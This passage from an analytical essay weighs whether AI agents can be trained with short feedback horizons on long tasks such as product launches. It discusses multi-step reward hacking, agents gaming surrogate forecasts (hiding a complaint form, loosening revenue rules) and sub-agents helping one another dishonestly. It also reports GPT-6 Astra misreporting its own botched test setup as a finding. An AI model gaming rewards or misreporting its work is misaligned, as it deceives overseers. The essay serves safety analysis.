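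An older method, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, does not need the assumption. The developer gives each situation a score, called a potential, and adds every change in that score to the agent's reward. At the end of the task, the potential returns to zero and the agent receives its ordinary final reward. If training doesn't discount later rewards, the changes add up to the same total for every attempt that starts from the same place, so they can't affect which policy is best, even if the scores are wrong.

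Suppose the company running the product programme scores its prospects at 40 before the payment system is rebuilt. The delay from the rebuild lowers the score to 35, so the agent receives a reward of −5 in month three. In month twelve the new system handles a rush of customers, the score rises from 50 to 80, and the agent receives a reward of 30. As with monthly milestones, the agent learns the rebuild's value only if training credits that later gain to the rebuild in month three.

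A progress reward of this kind makes it cheaper to train on outcomes that arrive late, but it doesn't shorten the feedback horizon. The incentive for multi-step reward hacking also remains, because the final reward still reinforces every step of the hack. A company could therefore reward its agent every day and get none of the protection that a horizon limit provides.

If the potential perfectly estimated how well the rest of the programme could go, the rebuild would raise the score immediately, and a horizon limit would not reduce capability. The same would be true under MONA if approval were perfectly accurate.

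Fu and colleagues kept the long horizon in their training by adding the result of the whole attempt to the reward for every segment. Without that addition, the success rate on the longest problems was 6.3% instead of 19.1%, barely above the model's rate before training. They attribute the benefit mainly to the model learning to present an answer in the right format before running out of tokens. An overseer could probably teach that in other ways.

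Hu and colleagues deliberately reward progress in a way that changes the training goal. A failed attempt earns up to 0.25 points for progress, and a successful one earns 1.25. No single failure can outscore a success, but a less reliable agent can still score higher on average. An agent that succeeds in 50% of attempts and nearly finishes the rest averages about 0.75, while one that succeeds in 55% and makes no progress in the rest averages about 0.69. They accept this because removing the credit for unfinished work would give all failed attempts the same score again.

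They also ran a version that comes close to testing a horizon limit. It rewarded the agent at each turn for how complete its work was and passed no later reward back to earlier turns. Its average score was 0.29, the same as with the full horizon, though it fully solved one task in five attempts instead of two. This version also rewarded the level of progress instead of the change, and 18 tasks are too few to measure a small loss. Still, there is no sign of a large loss, at least where a program can measure progress exactly.

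### Assigning credit in hindsight

Some methods wait for the final result and then work out which actions deserve credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent itself to do this. After a successful attempt, the method shows the model how the task ended and measures the probability the model now gives each action it took. It then divides each probability by the average for all the actions in the attempt. An action with a ratio of 1.5 gets one and a half times the usual hindsight credit, and one with a ratio of 0.6 gets less. Training combines this credit with the ordinary reward for the whole attempt.

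With a model of 7 billion parameters, the method raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping site and from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks. It reduces the number of attempts needed, but training still has to wait for the results. It also depends on some attempts succeeding and on the model identifying the cause of success reasonably well. After a successful product launch, a model might credit the rebuild because that explanation sounds convincing, even if customers came for the low price.

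*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, found that researchers across the field respond to late results by replacing a single final score with more frequent signals. The survey warns that training and evaluation may then share the same mistaken idea of progress, and an agent could score higher on the evaluation by learning to satisfy that idea.

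### From hours to months

Alibaba's run needed 48 updates. If each update had to wait for fresh results from eighteen-month product programmes, the run would take 48 × 1.5 = 72 years. Better credit assignment might reduce the number of updates, but it can't make the final profit arrive sooner. Developers can use monthly progress rewards to update the agent before a programme ends, but they then have to predict the rest of the result, and the accuracy of that prediction limits how good the training can be.

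A company could save time by running all 24,576 programmes in parallel, and it would have every result after eighteen months. At $1 million per programme, this would cost about $25 billion. The company would also lose much of what makes reinforcement learning work, because every attempt would come from the same untrained agent. In ordinary training, each update changes what the agent tries next, so the agent can build on its earlier discoveries.

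More attempts per update make each update more reliable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares training with 5 and 64 attempts at each school maths problem. With 64, the model learned more from each problem but less for the same computation, and both versions ended at about the same level. A developer short of calendar time might accept the extra computation, but it would not make a few updates equivalent to 48.

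Unlike maths problems, companies launched in parallel are all affected by the events of the same eighteen months. A recession or a new technology affects them together, so averaging over thousands of them doesn't remove its influence. If many of them sell similar products, they also take customers from one another. The agent might learn what worked in that period and fail in the next.

A developer could instead learn from agents that customers already use, with the customers paying for the programmes. Ngo expects roughly this for results that arrive after a week or a month. But customers start from different positions, so the developer would not have groups of 16 attempts at the same task to compare. Few customers would agree to let their agent try a doubtful strategy so that the developer could learn from it.

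### Learning from old results

The developer can also make several updates from each batch of results, but the data become stale as the agent changes with each update. If the developer makes m updates per batch, the data are on average (m − 1)/2 updates old. Wang and colleagues kept this average between 1 and 1.5 in their comparisons. Four updates per batch would give an average of 1.5 and cut the 72 years to 18. Making all 48 updates from one batch would take eighteen months, but the data would be 23.5 updates old on average.

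Developers can correct for staleness by giving more weight to actions that the current agent is more likely to take than the old one was. This correction becomes unreliable on long tasks. If the current agent is 1% more likely to take each of a thousand actions, it is about 21,000 times more likely to take the whole sequence, so one attempt could outweigh thousands of others. Developers therefore cap the weights, which keeps training stable but makes the correction incomplete.

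Early decisions are also hard to judge because their value depends on what the agent does afterwards. A rebuilt payment system may have earned nothing because the old agent never attracted enough customers to need it. The current agent might be much better at marketing, but the old results would still count against the rebuild. After eighteen months, the developer will probably want to train an entirely new model, which will have even less in common with the one that made the decisions.

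### Simulated and historical programmes

A simulator can compress months into minutes. Hu and colleagues built a task in which an agent controls a building's cooling for a simulated week, in fifteen-minute steps. An established energy-modelling program simulates the building. The agent has five hours for the whole task, including designing and testing two controllers. Physics determines most of what happens in a building, and engineers can check the model against real buildings.

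Customers and competitors are much harder to model. A small error may not matter when a person consults the simulator once, but an agent that trains on thousands of simulated launches will tend to find strategies the simulator overrates, such as a price at which simulated customers never leave. The developer would need real results to discover the error, and those take eighteen months.

Training on simulated profit also brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. The developer would give up the protection of a horizon limit in return for a forecast of the outcome.

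Historical cases come with real results, so there is no further wait. Stored attempts already help with shorter tasks. In one version of their method, Jiang and colleagues collect the model's successful attempts before training and use them to judge its later actions, which gives steadier guidance when new successes are rare. But these attempts come from the same model working on the same tasks, and the developer can still test any new action by running it.

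A company's archive doesn't allow this kind of test. Suppose it covers 1,000 launches, and in 200 of them the company rebuilt its payment system first. If the agent recommends a rebuild in one of the other 800, nobody knows what profit would have followed. The developer could compare the two groups, but the companies that rebuilt may have earned more anyway because they were richer to begin with. The archive contains even less evidence about strategies that none of the companies tried, where outcome feedback should have its greatest advantage over an overseer's judgement.

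A language model may also have read how a famous launch turned out. It could then choose the winning strategy from memory, and training would reward recall instead of judgement. Private records reduce this risk, as do launches that finished after the model's training data ends, but there are fewer of those. A successful launch could supply the intermediate points for a progress reward, much as a known solution does in Fu and colleagues' method. But a company can succeed in spite of many of its milestones, whereas a lemma's place in a mathematical proof shows why it was needed.

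Historical records remain useful for frequent decisions such as pricing and stock levels, but a developer with a horizon limit can also use them to train its overseer to forecast results. An archive of past launches can therefore improve foresight approval as well as outcome training, which reduces the advantage it gives outcome training.

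## How well distant value can be judged in advance

How much a horizon limit reduces an agent's capability depends on how well the overseer can judge distant value in advance. Late results would add nothing if the overseer could forecast perfectly, and the agent would learn nothing about distant value if the overseer guessed at random. Real overseers fall in between, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on the loss their mistakes can cause.

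### From errors in approval to lost value

Let Q(a) be the true long-run value of action a, which is the average total the company can still achieve if it takes that action and decides well afterwards. Let A(a) be the overseer's approval, and suppose it is never wrong by more than ε for any available action. The agent takes the action with the highest approval, â, although the best action is really a*. Then

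Q(a*) − Q(â) ≤ [A(a*) + ε] − [A(â) − ε] ≤ 2ε

The last step holds because â has at least as much approval as a*. Each decision therefore lowers the best total still achievable by at most 2ε, so T decisions lower it by at most 2εT.

Suppose the product programme could earn at most $100 million, and the overseer's estimates are always within $500,000 (0.5% of that maximum) of the true value. Rebuilding the payment system first would still allow the full $100 million, while adding features first would lower the maximum to $99.2 million. If the overseer undervalues the rebuild by $500,000 and overvalues the features by the same amount, the features look better, at $99.7 million against $99.5 million, and the company loses $800,000 by choosing them. Errors of this size could not reverse the choice if the options differed by more than $1 million, so each decision can lose at most 1% of the total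 value. In the worst case, ten such decisions lose 10% of it and a hundred lose all of it.

That worst case requires a near-tie at every decision and errors that always favour the wrong option. Suppose instead that the gap in value between the two options is equally likely to be anything from zero to 5% of the total, and that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The overseer then picks the wrong option about three times in a hundred decisions and loses about a quarter of a percent each time. The total loss is about 0.8%, compared with 100% in the worst case.

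Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An overseer who undervalues maintenance will do so every time, and the losses will add up. But an overseer who overestimates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Cutting the work into smaller steps raises T but doesn't necessarily increase the loss, because the overseer may make much smaller errors about each step.

The bound also compares the agent with a perfect one, whereas the capability cost compares it with the best agent that unrestricted training can produce for the same money. That agent makes mistakes too, particularly if it has learned from a few lucky or unlucky launches, so an overseer can have a large ε and still train a competitive agent. But ε has to cover every action the agent might find, including untried ones, and an overseer's average accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show how large its errors on untried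 actions could be. Errors do matter in practice, since short-horizon agents failed more often when Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in their grid game.

### Forecasting events

AI systems have become much better at predicting events, which is one part of the overseer's job. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten leading bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

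On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point gap is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 50% probability and giving it 41%, while a 0.26-point gap is the difference between 50% and 49.9%. The data don't establish an exact tie, since they would also fit a true gap of several points in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

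An overseer could therefore get forecasts of professional quality cheaply if it knew which bots to trust. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament did 12 points worse than the professionals. Metaculus chose its ten leading bots by their scores on other questions from the same tournament, and those questions resolved within months. Choosing forecasters this way for eighteen-month questions would take at least eighteen months.

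The questions also differ from the ones an overseer has to answer. A typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in one quarter. The overseer needs to know how much more the company will earn if it rebuilds the payment system than if it doesn't, and nobody can observe both results for the same company. A tie with professionals also doesn't mean that either team is accurate. If Barak and Edelman are right that predictions quickly become unreliable as they look further ahead, the best available forecast for month eighteen could still be poor.

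### Judging research before anyone does it

Research is a useful test of foresight because someone has to decide which projects deserve effort before knowing what they will produce. Recent tests of how well AI models can make this judgment appear to conflict.

The best result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test proposes each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate model writes the code and runs it. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four experts attempted the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt at each task became the human baseline.

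Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

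*TasteVal* rewards good experiments, but it also lets the model learn from each one before proposing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. An overseer that can design good experiments could still use them to improve foresight approval. Before rating the rebuild, for instance, it could simulate ten times the expected load on the old payment system to see whether the system fails. That takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on what happens in month twelve, but no experiment that short can show how many customers will arrive that month.

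Models do much worse when they have to judge a proposal without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers would score 77%.

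The human figure comes from ten researchers who rated the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their ratings, spending about ten minutes on each proposal in all. Before the discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among revised ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in. It reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. A single researcher giving a quick opinion would therefore be an unreliable overseer too.

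Some of the models' errors came from how they read the proposals. Reversing the order of a pair could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they were instructed not to. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but it was the only one to improve consistently among the five models whose amount of thinking Baig and colleagues varied. More thinking about each approval may therefore help some overseers and not others.

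We can't convert a score of 60% into a value of ε, because nobody carried out the proposals. When a model disagrees with the researchers, it could be right about which project would have achieved more. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a standard closer to real events, comparing more than 90,000 proposals from six models, which were given the research literature up to 2025, with the research published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but were much further from its concrete approaches. Human reviewers also rated the proposals that matched nothing in the later literature least likely to succeed. But publication shows what researchers chose to work on, which is only a rough guide to what was worth doing.

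Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest AI models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A reader can often find flaws in a study's design from its written description, but the value of its question may take years to become clear.

The research group Epoch AI used a different standard, which was whether a model's work would be acceptable from an employee. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found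 that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a model overseeing a copy of itself.

These results are compatible. A model can beat experts when it can try something, see a score and try again, yet choose badly between two plans it has to judge from written descriptions. It can also do most of a job well and still fail Epoch AI's standard because one mistake makes the result unusable. Approval for the product programme resembles *TASTE* more than *TasteVal*, so the weaker results are more relevant. But none of these tests measures ε, because none compares advance judgements about slow work with what the work eventually achieved.

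### Early signs of late results

Online companies have a more direct method, the A/B test, in which they randomly divide users into groups, show each group a different version of the product, and compare the results. If the result that matters takes a year to arrive, they can combine early measurements into a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines this as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and other facts about the users.

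The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the method. The company first learns to predict eventual results from early measurements, using old records that include both. It then runs a new experiment and collects only the early measurements. Finally, it applies the old prediction rule to each group and treats the difference between the groups' average predictions as the long-run effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. The assignment of users to groups has to be as good as random, and the relationship between early and late results has to be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the change has no long-run effect that the early measurements miss. Once the company knows those measurements and the users' characteristics, knowing which version a user saw doesn't help it predict the late result.

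In the payment system example, surrogacy fails if the company measures only first-month sales, because the index won't reflect the benefit of the rebuild. Adding the result of a load test to the index might fix this. In general, surrogacy becomes more plausible as the index includes more early measurements, but somebody has to think of the right ones.

A surrogate index, which predicts late results from early ones, can also fail when a hidden factor affects both. Loyal customers tend to buy more in their first month and to stay longer, so in past data high early sales predict high retention. A promotion may raise early sales without making anyone loyal, and the index will then overestimate the promotion's effect on retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the extreme case, called the surrogate paradox,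 in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

Surrogate indices still often work well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions at Netflix with results after two months. The predictions and results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant effect, but most changes had none, which made agreement fairly easy. The figures for adoption decisions are more informative. For every 100 changes that the two-month results would have led Netflix to adopt, the index picked out 65. It also picked out about 17 that the two-month results did not support.

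*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to measuring how much capability short horizons lose, and it covers the same eighteen-month period as the product programme. It studied rules for deciding which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing practice, which is unsurprising because a discount lowers revenue at first even if it keeps the subscriber. A rule trained on a surrogate index performed about as well as one trained on actual eighteen-month revenue. So for this decision, a good forecast could replace the wait with little or no loss.

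The outcome of this decision was unusually easy to forecast, though, because the newspaper had many similar subscribers, only a few possible discounts, and old records of how long people stayed. A company launching a new product has none of these advantages.

Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, have similar advantages on a much larger scale. In 2023 Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao described a podcast recommender at Spotify designed to improve people's listening over months instead of maximising immediate clicks. It uses data from past listeners to estimate how much a newly discovered podcast is likely to add to someone's later listening, and takes that estimate into account when ranking podcasts. In A/B tests, it produced substantially better long-term results than recommenders that optimise the usual short-term measures.

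Training on later listening beat training on clicks, which supports part of the case for outcome feedback. But the recommender chooses using a forecast trained on earlier results, so it doesn't have to wait months before each choice. An overseer who gives foresight approval could use the same kind of forecast.

### When an agent aims at the forecast

A forecast that works well for people's ordinary decisions can fail once an agent searches for actions that score highly on it. Suppose an agent considers ten plans of equal value, and the overseer's errors are random with a standard deviation of $1 million. On average, the plan the overseer rates highest will look about $1.5 million better than it is. With a thousand plans, the overestimate grows to about $3.2 million. This overestimate does no harm if the plans are equally good. But if the overseer makes larger errors about strange plans than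 about familiar ones, the agent will tend to choose strange plans over better ones.

Optimizing a surrogate index can also destroy the relationship that made its forecast accurate. Suppose a company's old records show that customers who don't complain in the first month usually stay for years. An agent rewarded for predicted retention might make the complaint form hard to find. Complaints would fall and the index would rise, but customers would be no happier. Few complaints indicated satisfaction in the old records because nobody was hiding the form.

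A capable overseer who sees the proposal to move the complaint form can reject it, whatever the index predicts. This protection comes from combining a forecast with an explanation of why the action should work. An automatic index based only on the number of complaints lacks it, even with a one-step horizon.

The usual remedy is to compare the forecasts with what eventually happens and correct them. After a year, the company would notice that customers were leaving and adjust the index to give little weight to a low number of complaints. This improves the forecasts, but it also lets late results influence training again.

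### Overseers who learn from outcomes

Whether this is dangerous depends on whose outcomes the overseer learns from. Suppose a company trains its overseer on a thousand past launches and then leaves it unchanged while the agent trains. The overseer may learn that rebuilding a payment system before launch usually improves the outcome. The agent benefits from that lesson but can't change what the overseer has learned, so it gains no reward by preparing a hack that takes effect later.

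The overseer can still learn to approve of other people's tricks from the archive. If companies that loosened their rules for counting revenue later reported higher profits, the overseer may learn to approve of loosening the rules without understanding why it predicts success. The agent then gets immediate approval for the first step of a hack that a manager invented years ago. A prediction market could mislead the overseer in the loan task in the same way.

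The risk grows if the company keeps updating the overseer with the agent's own results. The agent might change the revenue rule and later offer cancellable contracts, each for a harmless reason. If the recorded profit is high, the overseer learns to rate both actions more favourably. The next agent then gets more approval for each action and takes both more often. Later events never change the reward for an action already taken, so each action still has a short feedback horizon. But over several rounds, training can reinforce the whole hack, much as keeping the most profitable of ten agents would.

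This process would be slow if results took eighteen months to arrive, but it could run fifty rounds a year if they took a week. It would also be weaker than ordinary outcome training, because the overseer has to learn a general pattern before it can pass it on, and a careful overseer might recognise the pattern as fraud.

The danger is smallest where the agent can't easily influence how the company records the result. An agent would struggle to fake whether a payment system survived a rush of customers if someone else runs the servers, but it may control the accounting rules that determine a profit figure. A company could let its overseer learn freely from records the agent can't easily influence and have auditors check the rest. It could also add known frauds to the archive, label them as failures, and test whether the overseer still approves of their early steps.

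The strictest precaution is to exclude all of the agent's own results. The overseer would then learn nothing from strategies that only the agent has tried, which are the ones the overseer is least able to judge in advance.

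## Whether long tasks can be split into parts judged separately

An overseer who can't tell whether an eighteen-month plan will succeed can often tell whether a day's work is good. Decomposition uses this by splitting a long task into parts. In the strict sense, the developer also rewards each part only for its own quality, so later events don't change the reward. If most long tasks can be split this way, a developer could keep feedback horizons short and still sell agents that handle long projects.

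### Splitting, solving, checking and combining

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the task into smaller questions whose answers would help with the original one.
2. Solve each of them.
3. Check each answer by itself.
4. Combine the answers into an answer to the original question.

Any part that is still too big to check goes through the same four steps, which produces a tree of tasks with the smallest at the bottom. Splitting is itself a task in this tree. An agent has to propose the smaller questions, and the overseer has to judge whether answers to them would be enough.

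One question for month three of the product programme is whether the old payment system could cope with the launch. The agent could ask how many payments the system can process per minute, how many customers will arrive in the first month, and how long a rebuild would take. An engineer can check the payments-per-minute figure in an hour by repeating the load test, without knowing the marketing plan. An overseer can judge much of the programme in the same way, without waiting for the launch, including the code for a payment page, a comparison of suppliers' quotes and a translated contract.

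Other decisions depend on several parts at once. An overseer may agree that the rebuild is well designed, but whether to do it in month three or month nine depends on how much cash is left and how fast the other teams are working. Parts can also conflict. The design agent might make signing up easier by asking customers for less information, which leaves the fraud agent with too little to detect fraud. Sometimes the company should abandon the plan altogether. If a competitor started giving away a similar product in month ten, finishing the programme would waste eight months even if every part were on schedule.

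The company can turn each of these decisions into another question, such as "Given these twelve reports, should we continue?" An agent can answer in an afternoon, and an overseer can rate the answer the same day, but a good rating requires a forecast of the next eight months. The need to judge distant value in advance therefore remains, concentrated in the decisions about how to split the work and combine the results. Splitting still helps if a programme contains thousands of tasks and only a few dozen such decisions, because the company can devote much more oversight to each decision. However, a mistake in one of them can waste all the work that depends on it.

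### Summarising a book from its parts

An early OpenAI experiment used decomposition in the strict sense. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for it to read at once. The method was a simple form of iterated amplification.

A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then combined the summaries of about a dozen sections into one, and so on until a single summary covered the whole book. Its input also included its summaries of earlier passages, for context. People compared pairs of summaries, judging each only against the text the model was given, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. A reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. No reward passed from one summary to another, so the feedback horizon was a single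 summary.

Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the data without decomposition would cost more than 50 times as much per example, because someone would have to read the whole book first.

They tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any individual task, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

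Many of the summaries read like lists of events, and others were wrong because the model lacked context. In one case, the model saw only a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, and it reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Splitting a task also loses information that is spread thinly. A novel may hint at growing resentment in twenty chapters, each time too briefly for a chapter summary to mention. A company could miss a serious problem in the same way if a dozen teams each noticed a few irritated customers and none thought it worth reporting.

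Wu and colleagues found it hard to train models to combine parts. A model trained only on the opening sections of books, and on combining those, did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model they trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. They left open whether longer training episodes, covering more of the tree, would work better.

The study didn't train a model end to end for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the model's summaries and human ones came from judging the parts separately. Some of the gap came from GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. A current model could avoid the mistake about the dance by reading the whole chapter.

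### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Now suppose three agents attempt each step independently and the majority decides. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three make a mistake, which has a probability of

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

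The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7%, with three times the computation. This estimate is slightly low, because two wrong agents may give different answers, so that neither answer gets a majority.

The vote works only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose that one error in ten comes from something all the agents share, such as a misleading instruction, so that on 0.01% of steps they all give the same wrong answer. The chance of success is then about 90%, and adding more agents can't raise it. Copies of one model are likely to share such errors. If a hundred copies estimate how many customers will pay $30 a month, they may all rely on the same out-of-date market report.

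An error in the plan is worse, because every agent works correctly on the wrong task. If the plan is right 80% of the time, the success rate can't exceed 80%, however reliable the steps are. The agents could vote on the plan too, but they have probably learned the same ideas about what makes a good plan, and no quick test shows which plan is right.

Single mistakes do less damage in real projects. A company can usually fix a bug or apologise for a late delivery, so most mistakes don't ruin a product launch.

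### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach much further with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

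The researchers, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, used fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position it would produce. The system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they often came from confused reasoning. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

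If each answer is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the right one wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model's accuracy on each step is p = 0.999, close to the measured value, it would complete the puzzle only 35% of the time with a required lead of two votes, but 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

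The same analysis shows why small parts matter for this kind of vote. If each call made 1,000 moves and the system compared entire sequences, the cost at p = 0.999 would less than double. With 10,000 moves per call, it would rise more than 10,000-fold, because two calls would almost never produce the same correct sequence.

Shared errors were rare but did occur. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The system recovered because the right answer was still the most common one. If the model had usually made the same mistake on even one step, the whole attempt would have failed.

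Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and their main experiment tests only execution. Every prompt included the strategy, and each position had exactly one correct move. They also built a preliminary version in which some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. This version gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, where any proposed split is easy to test. They leave open which important tasks have no such decomposition, or have one that is too hard to find.

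This method could suit a company that has a million invoices to process by fixed rules. It helps much less with deciding when to launch a product, because the steps in that decision have no known right answers. The experiment also didn't train any models. It shows that a model can contribute to a very long task by doing one small step well, but not that short-horizon training is enough to produce a model that can divide up an unfamiliar task.

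### Why one agent loses its way

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied what happens when one model carries out a long plan by itself. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, a task can run for 69 steps and still succeed half the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it can run for 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

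Under a horizon limit, a developer can still improve single steps with immediate feedback, which can let its agent complete much longer tasks. But a loss of capability that looks tiny on each step can become large over a whole task. If outcome training gives a rival 99.9% per-step accuracy and the horizon limit leaves the developer at 99.8%, the rival's agent can handle tasks twice as long.

In practice, accuracy doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its attempts contained a mistake.

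To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the more the model made later. Larger models coped better with long records, but not with records full of errors. Deleting the earlier answers helped, which is one advantage of giving each part of a task to a fresh agent.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Splitting a task to protect an agent from its own mistakes therefore becomes less useful as models improve. In a harder version of the test, models had to add up a list of numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

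Majority voting increased these lengths only slightly, which seems to conflict with the Towers of Hanoi result. The difference is probably due to when the votes took place. Meyerson and colleagues corrected errors after each move, before another agent could build on them. A vote on the final total comes too late if most attempts already contain an error.

Sinha and colleagues note that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They gave the model the plan and all the information it needed.

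### Dividing the work without dividing the reward

Many current agents split up their work as they go. *Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes an open-source system that the company Prime Intellect released in August 2026. The main agent writes code that starts other copies of the system as sub-agents, and these can start sub-agents of their own. Running on Claude Opus 5, the system scored 95.5%, above the reported score for human experts, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games.

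From the outside, this looks like decomposition. But the way an agent divides its work at run time doesn't determine how its developers reward it during training. A developer can choose either kind of reward for a single agent or for a team:

| | Reward for each part on its own merits | Reward for the final result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | Next-step approval, as in MONA | Alibaba's training on whole software repositories |
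| Several agents share the task | Book summaries by Wu and colleagues | Design, pricing and marketing agents all trained on profit |

Only the middle column keeps the feedback horizon short. Alibaba's QwenGyre can also train systems with sub-agents while rewarding the finished work. A developer could leave the sub-agents unchanged and train only the agent that assigns their tasks. If the reward is the profit in month eighteen, the feedback horizon is eighteen months, even if each sub-agent works for only ten minutes. So a company that sells a team of short-lived agents has not shown that short-horizon training is competitive.

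The distinction also affects safety. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with small, separate roles are easier to monitor and find it harder to cooperate on something harmful. The argument is plausible when each agent sees only one position of a puzzle, but less reassuring when sub-agents can keep their own records and exchange messages, as they can in Prime Agent. If training rewards all of them for the same final result, each also has an incentive to help the others achieve it, even dishonestly.

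Farquhar and colleagues' loan task produced dishonest help only when training rewarded the rewriting step for the later decision. Hu and colleagues stopped later progress rewards from reaching earlier turns and saw no fall in the average score. Both experiments directly compared separate and end-to-end rewards, but they used tasks that finish quickly. To learn about the product programme, a developer would have to train the same team of agents with the same tools and budget, varying only whether each agent's reward depends on the final profit.

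Splitting at run time also makes progress harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues distinguish an agent from its harness, the software around it that runs tools, stores notes, retries failed steps and starts sub-agents. They report that the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness. So when a new product handles longer projects, the improvement could come from longer feedback horizons, better training on single steps, or a better harness with no new training.

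### What growing task length shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Despite its name, the time horizon measures task length, not the feedback horizon.

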